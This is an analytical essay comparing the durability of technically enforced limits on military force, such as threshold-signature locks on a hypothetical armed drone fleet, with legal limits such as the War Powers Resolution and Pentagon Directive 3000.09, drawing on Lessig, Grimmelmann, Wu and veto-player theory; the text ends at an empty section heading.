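# Whether technically enforced constraints on force are more durable than legal ones

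## What is being compared, and what would count as durable?

Governments restrict their own use of armed force through rules in constitutions, statutes, treaties, military directives and contracts with suppliers. They also build restrictions into weapons, using locks, codes and software that will not act without the right input. People disagree about which lasts longer. Some think technology binds governments more firmly, because a lock works whether or not anyone wants to obey it. Others think it is weaker, because a few people can remove a lock, while changing a law may take a whole legislature. The question became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon and its AI suppliers fought over whether limits on military AI should be set in contracts, in the suppliers' software or only in the general law. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes that fight as a symptom of the government's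 shift to regulating military AI through private deals.

Here, a legal limit is a rule on the use of force that works through people who obey, interpret or enforce it. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, a president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report (or of the date it was due, if that came first) unless Congress authorizes the operation. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The deadline does not disable any weapons. According to Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, compliance depends mainly on the president's own sense of duty to follow the law.

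A technical limit is a feature of software or hardware that stops a weapon or an AI system from doing something, whatever its user wants. The standard military example is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A crew without the code cannot arm the weapon, even if they believe they should. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999) distinguishes law, which threatens punishment after an act, from code, which determines whether the act is possible.

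Real weapons often combine technical and legal limits, and it can be hard to tell from outside which one is constraining the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones. They can carry out an entire mission alone, but by the chief executive's account in 2023, an operator still makes the final call on each target, through some combination of system design and standard procedure. The limit is technical if the software waits for the operator's consent, and legal if the software would carry on regardless and a manual requires the operator to step in. According to the same article, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy prevent them from doing so.

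### Durability and reliability

Durability means how long a limit survives after the person or body it restrains starts wanting it gone, so age alone proves little. For example, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012 and requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through that review. The rule's first seven years are close to worthless as evidence of durability because it had apparently never constrained anyone.

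Reliability is a different property. A limit is reliable if it works on an ordinary day, when everyone responsible for it wants it to. Most official testing concerns this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive requires the military to test the hardware and software of the weapons it covers. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says a weapon must have demonstrated reliability "under realistic conditions." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill that goes somewhat further, requiring testers to show that systems function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." That standard covers an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon, but not a defense ministry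 that no longer wants its own safeguards. A drone could pass every one of these tests even if the ministry's programmers could delete the check in its software in an afternoon.

A constraint can also be durable but unreliable, as with a lock that jams one time in fifty but that nobody can remove from the weapon.

A limit can stay in place after it has stopped limiting, so durability here means that the limit still prevents the conduct it was meant to prevent. Congress has not repealed the War Powers Resolution in half a century, but that alone does not make it durable. By this measure, durability is a matter of degree, because a law that no longer stops a war may still shorten one or force a president to explain himself. Anderson and *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, both credit the Resolution with some remaining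 influence of this sort.

### How a legal limit ends

A legal rule can end openly when whoever made it repeals it. Congress repealed the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq in late 2025. That law permitted force rather than limiting it, but the procedure is the same. Rules lower in the legal order can be changed with fewer formal steps. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The directive's text is now due for regular change, though the rule won't necessarily get weaker.

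Reinterpretation changes what a law covers without changing its words. The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, is an example. The administration filed its report on March 2, which put the 60-day deadline at May 1. On May 1 President Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of April 7. At the time the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 it had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship and disabled its engine. Earlier administrations had set precedents for this kind of reading. The Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own report, so the 60-day clock kept restarting. The Obama administration maintained that its bombing in Libya was too limited to count as "hostilities". Executive Functions says the 2026 reading stretches the law so far that it is wrong, but grants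 that it builds on the older ones.

A waiver is an exception that the rule itself provides. Under Directive 3000.09, certain high officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need," a phrase that Human Rights Watch counts among the policy's loopholes. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reasons and expected duration. The notice comes after the waiver, so it does not prevent the exception.

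A government can also ignore a rule without offering any argument, provided no one is both able and willing to penalize it. The War Powers Resolution looks easy to ignore because, as Executive Functions observes, no court has ever enforced it. Yet the administration chose a strained reading of the law over open defiance, even though senior officials had been calling it unconstitutional. Governments usually make the same choice, which is why the line between reinterpreting a rule and ignoring it is blurred in practice.

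Finally, a rule with an end date can expire, so its opponents only have to prevent its renewal.

### How a technical limit ends

Some limits come with an off switch, such as a maintenance mode or a setting that a technician can change, and the simplest way to remove the limit is to use it. If there is no switch, the owner can reprogram the device with software that lacks the check, or a technician can open the casing and replace the part that does the checking. An unauthorized person can also break the limit by finding a flaw in the system or stealing the secret that unlocks it.

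The remaining route is to acquire a different system that never had the limit and put the old one in storage with its safeguards intact. This is easy to overlook because it involves no tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, raise this concern in their plan for AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. They consider tampering during manufacture, tampering in a known data center and the diversion of chips to a secret one, but they separately discuss large stockpiles of ordinary chips, which would let a state break the rules without touching a protected device. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 encouraged a similar approach for software when it told the department, in words Tillipman quotes, to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints."

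A treaty that lapses through inaction frees the party it restrained, but a technical system can be designed so that expiry deprives that party of the use of its machine. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each version of the rules has a limited life, such as three months, and a chip whose rules have expired locks down until its operator installs new ones. The drawback is that anyone whose consent is necessary for renewal can threaten to withhold it to extract concessions from everyone else, so Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules while talks continue.

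### Binding an outsider, a subordinate and the owner

None of these routes is open to everybody, so calling a limit strong makes little sense without saying against whom. Designers in computer security start from a threat model, a statement of which attackers and which attacks a measure is meant to stop. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, used this idea to criticize a plan to build new security hardware into personal computers. One feature would let a computer prove to others that nobody had altered its software. That helps an owner who fears viruses, but it works equally well against an owner who altered the software on purpose. Schoen objected that the design treated the owner as one more attacker. Most locks protect an owner who keeps a key, and he noted that designs that treat the owner as an attacker were the exception in the history of the field.

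For weapons, three positions matter: outsider, subordinate and owner. An outsider, such as a thief or an enemy, has no right to the system and must break in. A subordinate, such as a pilot or a battery commander, handles the system lawfully but has no authority to change it. The owner lawfully controls the system and can change it. The owner of a state's weapons is in practice the executive, meaning the government of the day and the ministry that buys and maintains them. A legislature or a court belongs to the same state but has no technicians of its own working on the weapons.

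A statute does almost nothing to deter a thief, who has already broken one law by taking the drone. It can strongly deter a subordinate, who faces a court-martial, but whether it restrains the owner depends on whether some other part of the state will act. A coded lock works as well against a subordinate who lacks the code as it does against a thief, and it works well against both. It may do very little to restrain the owner unless it is designed so that someone else controls something the owner needs. Much of the disagreement over whether technology binds harder than law arises because people are thinking about restraining different people.

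### Signatures, thresholds and signing keys

In cryptography, a digital signature is a number that a keyholder computes from a message with a secret key. A device that stores the matching public key can check that the signature came from that keyholder and matches the message. If anyone alters the message, the check fails. The device cannot produce such a signature itself, because the secret key stays with the keyholder.

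Threshold authorization extends this to a group by requiring valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* keyholders. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 5, any three keyholders can approve an action. Two corrupt keyholders cannot approve it by themselves, and if two are dead or unreachable, the remaining three still can. Three refusals block the action. The simplest way to build this is to store the five public keys in the device and have it count the valid signatures.

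A more elegant method splits one key into shares. A 3-of-5 scheme uses a curve *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random, and gives each keyholder one point on it. The arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Three points determine the curve and therefore *s*. Any two points are consistent with every possible value of *s*, so two keyholders who pool their points learn nothing about *s*. In threshold signing, each keyholder signs with a share, and the partial results combine into one valid signature.

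Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, built schemes of this kind for equipment such as drone fleets and timed them on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. In the slowest configuration, a keyholder took about 232 milliseconds to sign and the receiving device took about two seconds to check the signature. In one version, a dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, so the dealer has held the whole key at some point; another version has no dealer.

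The signing key that matters for durability is the secret that lets its holder issue software a device will accept as genuine. The keyholders' signatures determine whether an action goes ahead, while the signing key determines which program counts those signatures. Its holder could issue a program that accepts a single signature or does not count them at all. Designers can put a threshold on this power too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that changes to their chips' rules should need the signatures of every approver, or of *k* out of *n*, and they generally assume chips that prevent a return to an older version.

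### The 1,000 drones

The example used for this comparison is a state with 1,000 armed drones, which may fire only if 3 of 5 designated officials approve. The officials come from different institutions (for instance, the defense minister, the senior military commander, a judge, the chair of a legislative committee and an independent inspector). Each official's successor in office takes over the role. The executive, which owns and maintains the fleet, is the party that may later want the limit removed.

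In version A, a statute requires the three approvals. The drones don't check for them and will fire on an operator's command, but a commander who gives that command without the approvals breaks the law. In version B, there is no statute. Each official holds a key, and the drones' software will not release a weapon until it has verified three signatures on the order. Version C has both the statute and the software.

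The example is invented but plausible. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported its schedule in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes hardware interlocks that would require both a commander and a legal officer, administered separately, to allow a given class of engagement before it proceeds. The Senate committee's draft leans toward version C because it would require by statute that autonomous weapons have means of human intervention and manual control.

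The size of the fleet also matters. Once someone has written and signed a software update, sending it to 1,000 drones is little harder than sending it to one, but replacing a circuit board means working on each drone separately.

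## Why might code bind harder than law?

The best-known argument that code binds harder than law comes from Lessig, a professor of constitutional law who asked in the late 1990s what controls people's behavior on the internet. He identified four constraints that apply both online and offline. Law threatens punishment, social norms bring disapproval, and markets charge a price. The fourth is architecture, the physical world as people find it or have built it, such as the distance between two towns or the lock on a door. On this view, software is the architecture of the online world, and a password keeps strangers out of a site much as a lock keeps them out of a building.

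A technical constraint can substitute for a legal one. In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) imagines that too many people are stealing car radios. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, which might work but would be barbaric. Manufacturers could instead program each radio to play in only one car, which would make a stolen radio worthless. Versions A and B of the 1,000 drones present the same choice between threatening to punish a commander who fires without three approvals and building drones that will not fire without them.

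Before Lessig, another lawyer, Reidenberg (1998), argued in *Lex Informatica* that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on everyone who uses a network, and that policymakers should recognize and encourage such rules. Lessig credits him with the idea but prefers his own name for it, "code is law."

The slogan "code is law" is a poor definition. *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a post on a legal blog, objected that if anything that regulates behavior is law, then physics, greed and human eyesight are law too. Lessig had conceded that code and law differ, and said only that people learn something by ignoring the differences for a while. Those differences matter for durability, and he sets them out in an appendix to the book.

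### Before the deed or after it

Law and norms let people act and punish them afterward. Lessig gives the example of someone breaking into a neighbor's air-conditioned house when it is empty for the weekend. Trespass law and the neighbor's anger affect the intruder after he has broken in, but the lock on the door hinders him as he tries to get in. Lessig's 1999 article makes the same point with a brick wall, since nobody walks through one and is punished for it later.

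Whether a constraint acts before or after a violation matters more for armed force than for trespass, because a burglar can return what he took, but a missile strike can't be undone. If only a statute requires approvals, a commander can fire without them, and an investigation follows only if someone in the government wants one. If the weapon's code requires the approvals, it prevents the commander from firing without them.

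Lessig himself complicates this contrast. To an observer, law acts after the deed, but the person it governs may feel constrained by it long beforehand. He says that he pays his taxes because he has made the rule his own, not because he fears jail. People who have absorbed a rule in this way may follow it even when they would gain by breaking it. Military training aims at much the same result, so in a disciplined force a statute against firing without approval might prevent almost every such shot without a single prosecution.

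Lessig adds that internalizing a rule takes work. An army must repeat that work with each intake of recruits, and the government that pays for the training can change what the instructors teach.

### No police and no court

Lessig also stresses that architecture, unlike law, is "self-executing." Police must catch an offender, prosecutors must charge him and a court must convict him before a law has its full effect, whereas a lock works without them. Once installed, an architectural constraint keeps working until somebody stops it.

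The core of the case for durability is that technical enforcement changes what happens when people do nothing. A legal limit holds only as long as every commander and operator keeps choosing to respect it, and any one of them can break it at any time. A technically enforced limit stays in place even if everyone is lazy, frightened or indifferent, and a person who wants it gone has to act to remove it.

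Architecture also works on people who know nothing about it. A lock stops a thief who has not noticed it, whereas a law can guide only people who have heard of it. In a weapon, this protects against deceit as well as ignorance. Suppose a commander falsely tells an operator that the three approvals have come through. Under version A, the operator fires in good faith. Under version B, the drone's software checks for the signatures, finds none and does not release the weapon.

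In Lessig's own example about armed force, however, code would remove a constraint. He writes that in the original design of American nuclear missiles, crews in the silos were to launch them on orders and faced a court-martial if they disobeyed. Tests showed that the crews were not fully reliable, because a person still had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would be more reliable, but it would also remove the crews' discretion, a check that some people might value.

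Self-executing code serves whatever its designer wants, so it can just as easily guarantee that a weapon fires as that it does not. Law is a weak way to forbid a shot because it depends on people, but that dependence also gives soldiers a chance to refuse an order to shoot. A government that automates its forces to keep them within a limit may lose the soldiers who would have refused to exceed that limit if the government dropped it.

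### A warning that some readers took as a promise

Lessig was responding to a common belief of the mid-1990s, that governments could never control the internet, and did not write to praise code. The internet's basic protocols moved data without showing who had sent it or what it contained, so officials could not easily trace a speaker or block a subject. People who held this belief expected a technical limit on the state to last.

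In *On liberty in cyberspace*, Lessig wrote that no thought was more dangerous to liberty online than this "faith in freedom guaranteed by the code." The code could change, because engineers could add layers on top of the old protocols to identify users and label content. Companies were already building such layers for their own reasons, and governments could help them. In the book he repeats that people make code and never find it, which leaves open who will make it and with what values.

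Governments can also pressure the people who write the code. When American telephone networks went digital, the new design happened to make wiretapping difficult. As Lessig recounts, Congress responded by requiring telephone companies to choose a design that made wiretapping easier. The technical obstacle had restrained the police only until the legislature gave orders to the companies that controlled it.

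Lawrence Lessig argued in "Code Is Law" that technical protections against a government would not last on their own. He wanted citizens to hold code to constitutional values, as they do statutes, and feared they would leave the choice of values to programmers and companies.

Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, found optimistic claims in the literature that code would become "a kind of utopian sovereign" and do better than the state. Some people treated code as a substitute for politics. After the Supreme Court upheld longer copyright terms in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, many internet activists wanted to lobby Congress or even amend the Constitution, but some proposed writing "law-busting" programs instead. Wu quotes an observer who thought technical people were better off writing code than joining the political process.

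Some people hope that a technical limit can restrain a state because it works without anyone's obedience. They accept Lessig's account of how a lock works but leave out his question about who makes it.

### Rules without judgment

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, agreed with Lessig that software regulates people but thought he had put it in the wrong category. Software works automatically and takes effect before someone acts, as a wall does, but it is also "plastic," meaning that a programmer can make it do nearly anything she can describe precisely. For example, it can count signatures or distinguish a judge's key from a general's. This plasticity makes version B possible, and it also lets whoever controls the program replace the rule without rebuilding anything physical.

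Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle the outcome in advance, from standards, which require somebody to weigh the circumstances. "Urgent military need," the ground for waiving review under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, is a standard. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only rules, because no person exercises judgment between the input and the result. This removes one of the easiest ways to avoid a legal limit, which is to argue about what its terms cover. A president's lawyers can argue that a bombing campaign does not amount to "hostilities," but software that requires three valid signatures will reject two whatever the lawyers argue.

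Code has this advantage over law only when a rule is precise. Grimmelmann notes that some legal rules are too loose for a program to carry out. A requirement of three signatures is easy to code, but a requirement to fire only in self-defense is harder because an engineer would have to decide what counts as an attack. The dispute over the rule's meaning would then take place in the design office, where few outsiders would see it.

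Precision also has a drawback, because a program responds only to the facts its author thought relevant. If she later changes her mind, she can alter the rule for future cases but not for the one that has just gone wrong. Suppose an enemy's opening strike kills three of the five officials before their successors have received keys. The commander in version A can still fire to save a city and plead necessity at trial, while the fleet in version B does nothing because nobody can grant an exception.

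Courts routinely soften rules. Lessig points out that a judge asked to enforce a contract also considers mistake, impossibility and public policy, and may decline to enforce a harsh term. A program that carries out the same contract applies the harsh term anyway.

Diver (2022) argues in *Digisprudence* that code shapes what people can do more directly than law does, but lacks qualities that make legal rules legitimate. He calls the result "computational legalism," an extreme form of unreflective rule-following that programs impose on their users. Companies write most of this code in private, outside the procedures that bind a legislature, so Diver would judge software while its makers are still designing it. Above all, he wants people to be able to contest what a program does, which includes giving courts evidence they can examine. He also pairs each fault of code with a remedy, such as delay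 for its speed and oversight for its resistance to change.

Diver is concerned with the power of code over citizens, not with how long limits on governments survive, but his argument also bears on durability. People who cannot dispute a rule from inside a system will want some way to suspend it, and armed forces will want this more than most because they face real emergencies. A defense ministry offered version B would probably ask for an emergency override. Granting one would answer part of Diver's complaint, but it would also create a way to switch off the fleet's constraints. Refusing would give the ministry a strong and respectable reason to get rid of the whole system.

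### Attack and evasion

Software also fails differently from law. Someone who thinks they have found a legal loophole may wait years to learn whether it works, and a judge can still close it on grounds of fairness even if the wording allows it. Grimmelmann observes that an attacker who probes a program learns within milliseconds whether the attempt worked, and can have a computer make the next one. The Blaster worm of 2003 tried the same attack on one randomly chosen machine after another and may have infected more than a million. The mistake behind a flaw can be a single character. In the programming language C, "x = y" sets x to the value of y, while "x == y" tests whether they are equal, and programmers have opened many security holes by typing one for the other.

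Many people in the legal system, including opposing lawyers, prosecutors and judges, have the job of noticing when something has gone wrong, whereas a broken program may keep running with nobody watching. Anyone who replaces the program gains all the control over the activity that the original programmer had. This makes failure more abrupt and much more widespread for the drones in version B. A commander who defies the statute in version A misuses the drones under his command, but a flaw in version B's software is present in all 1,000 drones, and an intruder who exploits it could remove the approval requirement and lock out the five officials.

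Grimmelmann concludes that software is better suited to some regulatory jobs than others. He thinks it works well for online auctions, where the rules are simple and buyers and sellers have little to gain by going around the system. He is more doubtful about copy protection for music and films, because many of the people who run that software want to be free of it. Determined users can rebuild a program without the restriction they dislike, and hackers in the 1980s showed off their skill by stripping the protection from commercial software on floppy disks. A limit on a state's use of force looks much more like copy protection than like an auction, because it restrains the same government that operates the drones.

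Programmers can also use code to get around legal limits. Wu describes code as an "anti-regulatory mechanism" and compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who exploits the gap between a law's purpose and its practical reach. His main example is music sharing. Copyright owners had long enforced their rights against the few businesses able to distribute copies on a large scale. Peer-to-peer programs let listeners trade songs directly, so owners were left to pursue many individual users, and the statute, though unchanged, more or less stopped working against people who were good with computers.

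Wu compares using code to evade a law with lobbying for a better one. Evasion suits large, scattered groups with little political influence because they don't have to organize, as lobbying usually requires. He also thinks evasion works only against laws with particular weaknesses, and copyright had two, its reliance on middlemen and the public's relaxed attitude to copying at home. Lessig accepted Wu's point in the second edition of *Code*, remarking that a gun is a bit of code too.

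Wu's explanation of who evades the law does not extend to governments, which are hardly scattered groups without influence, but a government could use the same technique. Suppose the statute in version A forbids an operator to fire without three approvals. A ministry could buy drones that select and attack targets with no operator involved, and then argue that the statute does not cover them. The new design would have the same effect as a repeal. Technology that works well for enforcing limits also works well for evading legal ones, so a comparison that counts only enforcement overstates the case for technology.

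### An owner who can rewrite the code

Lessig's argument holds up well for a drone operator, but the features that stop an operator offer little protection against the executive that owns the fleet. The software can block a shot before it is fired, but enforcing its rules automatically does not prevent the executive from replacing it. If the ministry installs new software on Monday that requires one signature instead of three, all 1,000 drones will apply the new rule on Tuesday as strictly as they applied the old one.

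Grimmelmann distinguishes programmers from users. A programmer can build a calculator to show decimals or scientific notation, and the user has to live with the choice. He says this imbalance is part of what makes software effective as a regulator. But if the owner of a weapon is also its programmer, the imbalance favors the owner. Diver's book opens with a passage by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who describes the programmer as sole lawgiver of a universe and says that no emperor ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops." Weizenbaum was speaking figuratively, but his description is nearly literal for a fleet of armed drones.

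In a note to the 1999 article, Lessig explains that a government can regulate much better through closed software, which users cannot easily modify, than through open software, where users can remove any part they dislike. A technical limit therefore binds people who cannot change the code. A ministry that holds both the source code for its drones and the signing key can remove the limit, as a user of open software could. If it lacks either one, its position may be closer to that of the operator, who cannot change the code.

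He says much less about how code might restrain those who control it. His diagrams center on an individual under constraint, and governments appear mostly as bodies that use the constraints on others. When he turns to limits on government itself, he relies on constitutions, whose values people can change only through "a cumbersome and costly process." He asks what checks and balances would look like in code and admits that nobody has begun to understand this.

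The argument from inertia still partly holds against an owner. To escape version A, the executive needs a lawyer willing to write that the statute does not apply and an operator willing to fire. To escape version B, it needs engineers to write a new program and the holder of the signing key to sign it. Whether version B is harder to escape depends on who those people are and whether any of them can refuse.

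## How many people must agree to lift a legal limit on force?

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a change can be made. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the idea to compare how easily different governments can change policy. A legislative chamber counts as one player, which agrees by majority vote. A British-style single-party government has one veto player, while presidential systems and coalitions have several.

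Suppose the law requires three approvals before the drones can fire, and the players could change that to any number from zero to five. Each player will accept a new number only if it is closer to that player's favorite than three is. An executive that wants zero would accept zero, one or two. A legislature that wants two would accept only two. If both must agree, the rule can change only to two. Adding a second chamber that wants four makes any change impossible. But if the second chamber wants zero, as the executive does, the rule can still change only to two.

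A new player makes a rule more stable only if it would refuse a change that the others would accept. A player that always sides with an existing one adds no stability, and political scientists say that the existing player "absorbs" it. Stability depends on how far apart the players' preferences are as well as on the number of players. Tsebelis adds that policy is harder to change when each collective player, such as a legislative chamber, is united, because a divided chamber offers more possible majorities to bargain with.

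According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the theory predicts that countries with more veto players can commit themselves to a policy more firmly but adapt it less easily. Armed forces that expect their weapons to change every few months will resent a limit that is hard to adapt.

### From the Constitution down to a contract

In the United States, the number of people who must agree to end a limit depends heavily on where the limit is written. The table assumes every seat is filled and every member votes.

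| Where the limit is written | Formal way to end it | Fewest who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Amendment | 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 state legislatures |
| Statute | Repeal with the president's signature | 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president |
| Statute | Repeal over the president's veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | The president, on recent practice |
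| Pentagon directive | Cancellation or a new version | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense |
| Contract | Termination for the government's convenience | One contracting officer |

The president has no formal part in an amendment, but any 13 states can block one. Repealing a statute takes 279 people, though they may form very few veto players. In 2026 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, so the three institutions were close to being a single player. The Senate's 60-vote practice preserved a second player, because Republicans needed some Democrats to end debate on most bills. A simple majority of senators could end that practice for legislation, as it did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

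Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the United States can join it, but presidents have withdrawn from several on their own authority, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Constitution does not say who may withdraw, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979, when senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. In 2023, Congress tried to raise the number of people who must agree by forbidding a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

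A contract can restrict what the government does with a product. Changing its terms ordinarily requires both parties to agree, but standard federal terms let the government end the contract on its own and pay the supplier's costs.

### A directive that one official can rewrite

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is near the bottom of the table. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase has been in the directive since the original version (Department of Defense, 2012).

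This means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It does not mean that a human approves each shot, as many people believe. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the same primer, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. It also points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

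Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the policy in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same office, approved the version in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Her approval cancelled the old directive and brought the new one into force.

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. But when the military need is urgent, any one of these four can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review, so two people are enough to bypass it.

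The waiver leaves the human-judgment rule in force but removes the officials whose job is to verify that a design satisfies it, so fewer people check compliance. The deputy secretary, who grants waivers, also has a stake in fielding weapons quickly. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the manager who directs the buying and fielding of unmanned weapons reports to the deputy secretary.

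Some weapons need neither a review nor a waiver. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects. An official who can place a weapon in one of these categories does not need three signatures. No reviews had taken place by 2019, and Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

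Congress must be told about changes to the directive and waivers of it, but it has no vote on either. The secretary must report changes within 30 days, and the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* extends the duty to report waivers to "any successor directive," so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renumbering the policy. A Senate committee's 2026 draft would write the review into statute, which would move it several rows up the table.

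The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order to update the directive, told the secretary to make the new version consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." It also called for AI systems to be controllable and for commanders to remain accountable, so the order does not by itself show that the human-judgment rule would be removed. In a letter later that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He requested answers by June 26, but a senator's letter cannot delay a directive.

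The 90-day deadline for the update fell on September 3, and as of early December it is unclear whether the secretary met it. The rule's status was open to dispute even before the rewrite. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy on March 26, which is better evidence that it remained in force. But when one official can issue both a directive and a memo that conflicts with it, outsiders may struggle to tell which one applies. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said the executive can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress.

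### Getting around a rule without repealing it

The number of people who must agree under the formal procedure matters only if the executive has to use that procedure. One alternative is a waiver, which needs only as many people as the rule's drafters required.

A legal limit on force may go unenforced without anyone's active agreement, because the people who could punish a violation only have to ignore it. In the American executive, most of these people answer to the president. Federal prosecutors work under the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, and military commanders decide whether to send soldiers to a court-martial. Outsiders often cannot enforce the limit themselves. Like many presidential orders, NSPM-11 ends with a provision that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government.

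An expiry date makes a law easier to end. While a statute is in force, the House, the Senate and the president can each protect it by refusing to repeal it. Once it reaches its end date, supporters need all three to renew it, and 41 senators can let it lapse. Congress has set such a date for one of its own oversight tools. The Pentagon's duty to report each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons runs only through 2029.

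An executive may also be able to use powers it already holds instead of asking for new ones. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs authorization by statute. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to a memo of November 30, 2026, obtained by Vincent. Delegation might not give the Pentagon everything it wants from a full command, but it would let much of the work begin without a vote.

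The most important way to lift a legal limit on force is for the executive's own lawyers to reinterpret it. The Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department, normally issues the executive branch's authoritative interpretation of a law. Its opinions also protect the people who act on them, because any prosecution would have to come from the same department. The government can act on an opinion without a legislator agreeing to it or a judge reviewing it first.

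### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The 2011 air war in Libya shows how little agreement is needed to reinterpret a legal limit on force. President Obama reported the operation to Congress on March 21, so the War Powers Resolution's 60 days ran out on May 20. Congress had not authorized the campaign, but American forces kept refueling allied aircraft and firing missiles from drones under NATO command. To continue lawfully, the administration had to argue that these activities were not "hostilities."

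The lawyers who would ordinarily have settled the matter told the White House that the operations amounted to hostilities. They were Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought "hostilities" could be read narrowly enough to exclude the operations, and Obama sided with them.

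Koh defended the reading before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. He argued that the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the military means used were all limited. Four days earlier the House had voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, but it had also refused that day to cut off the money. Ten members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in October for lack of standing. The campaign ended on October 31, more than five months after the deadline.

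Krass and Johnson could give the president their opinions but could not veto his decision. When a president can choose among his lawyers' opinions, consulting more lawyers makes it easier for him to act, because he needs only one respectable lawyer who agrees with him, whereas it would be harder if he needed every lawyer's consent. Adding legal advisers can therefore weaken a limit on force unless their refusal is binding.

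Lawyers for the Trump administration took the argument further in the fall of 2025, as the administration's strikes on boats it suspected of carrying drugs approached the 60-day mark. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel. Drones carried out most of the attacks. If hostilities require danger to American troops, the United States might never start the 60-day clock when it fights with unmanned weapons at long range.

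A new reading of the law also shifts the burden of acting to those who want the limit back. Congress can pass a joint resolution ordering the president to withdraw the forces, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate failed to override him. If a president has reinterpreted the 60-day limit, opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators to restore it over his veto, more than the 218 and 60 an executive would need to repeal it.

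### The easiest route sets the number

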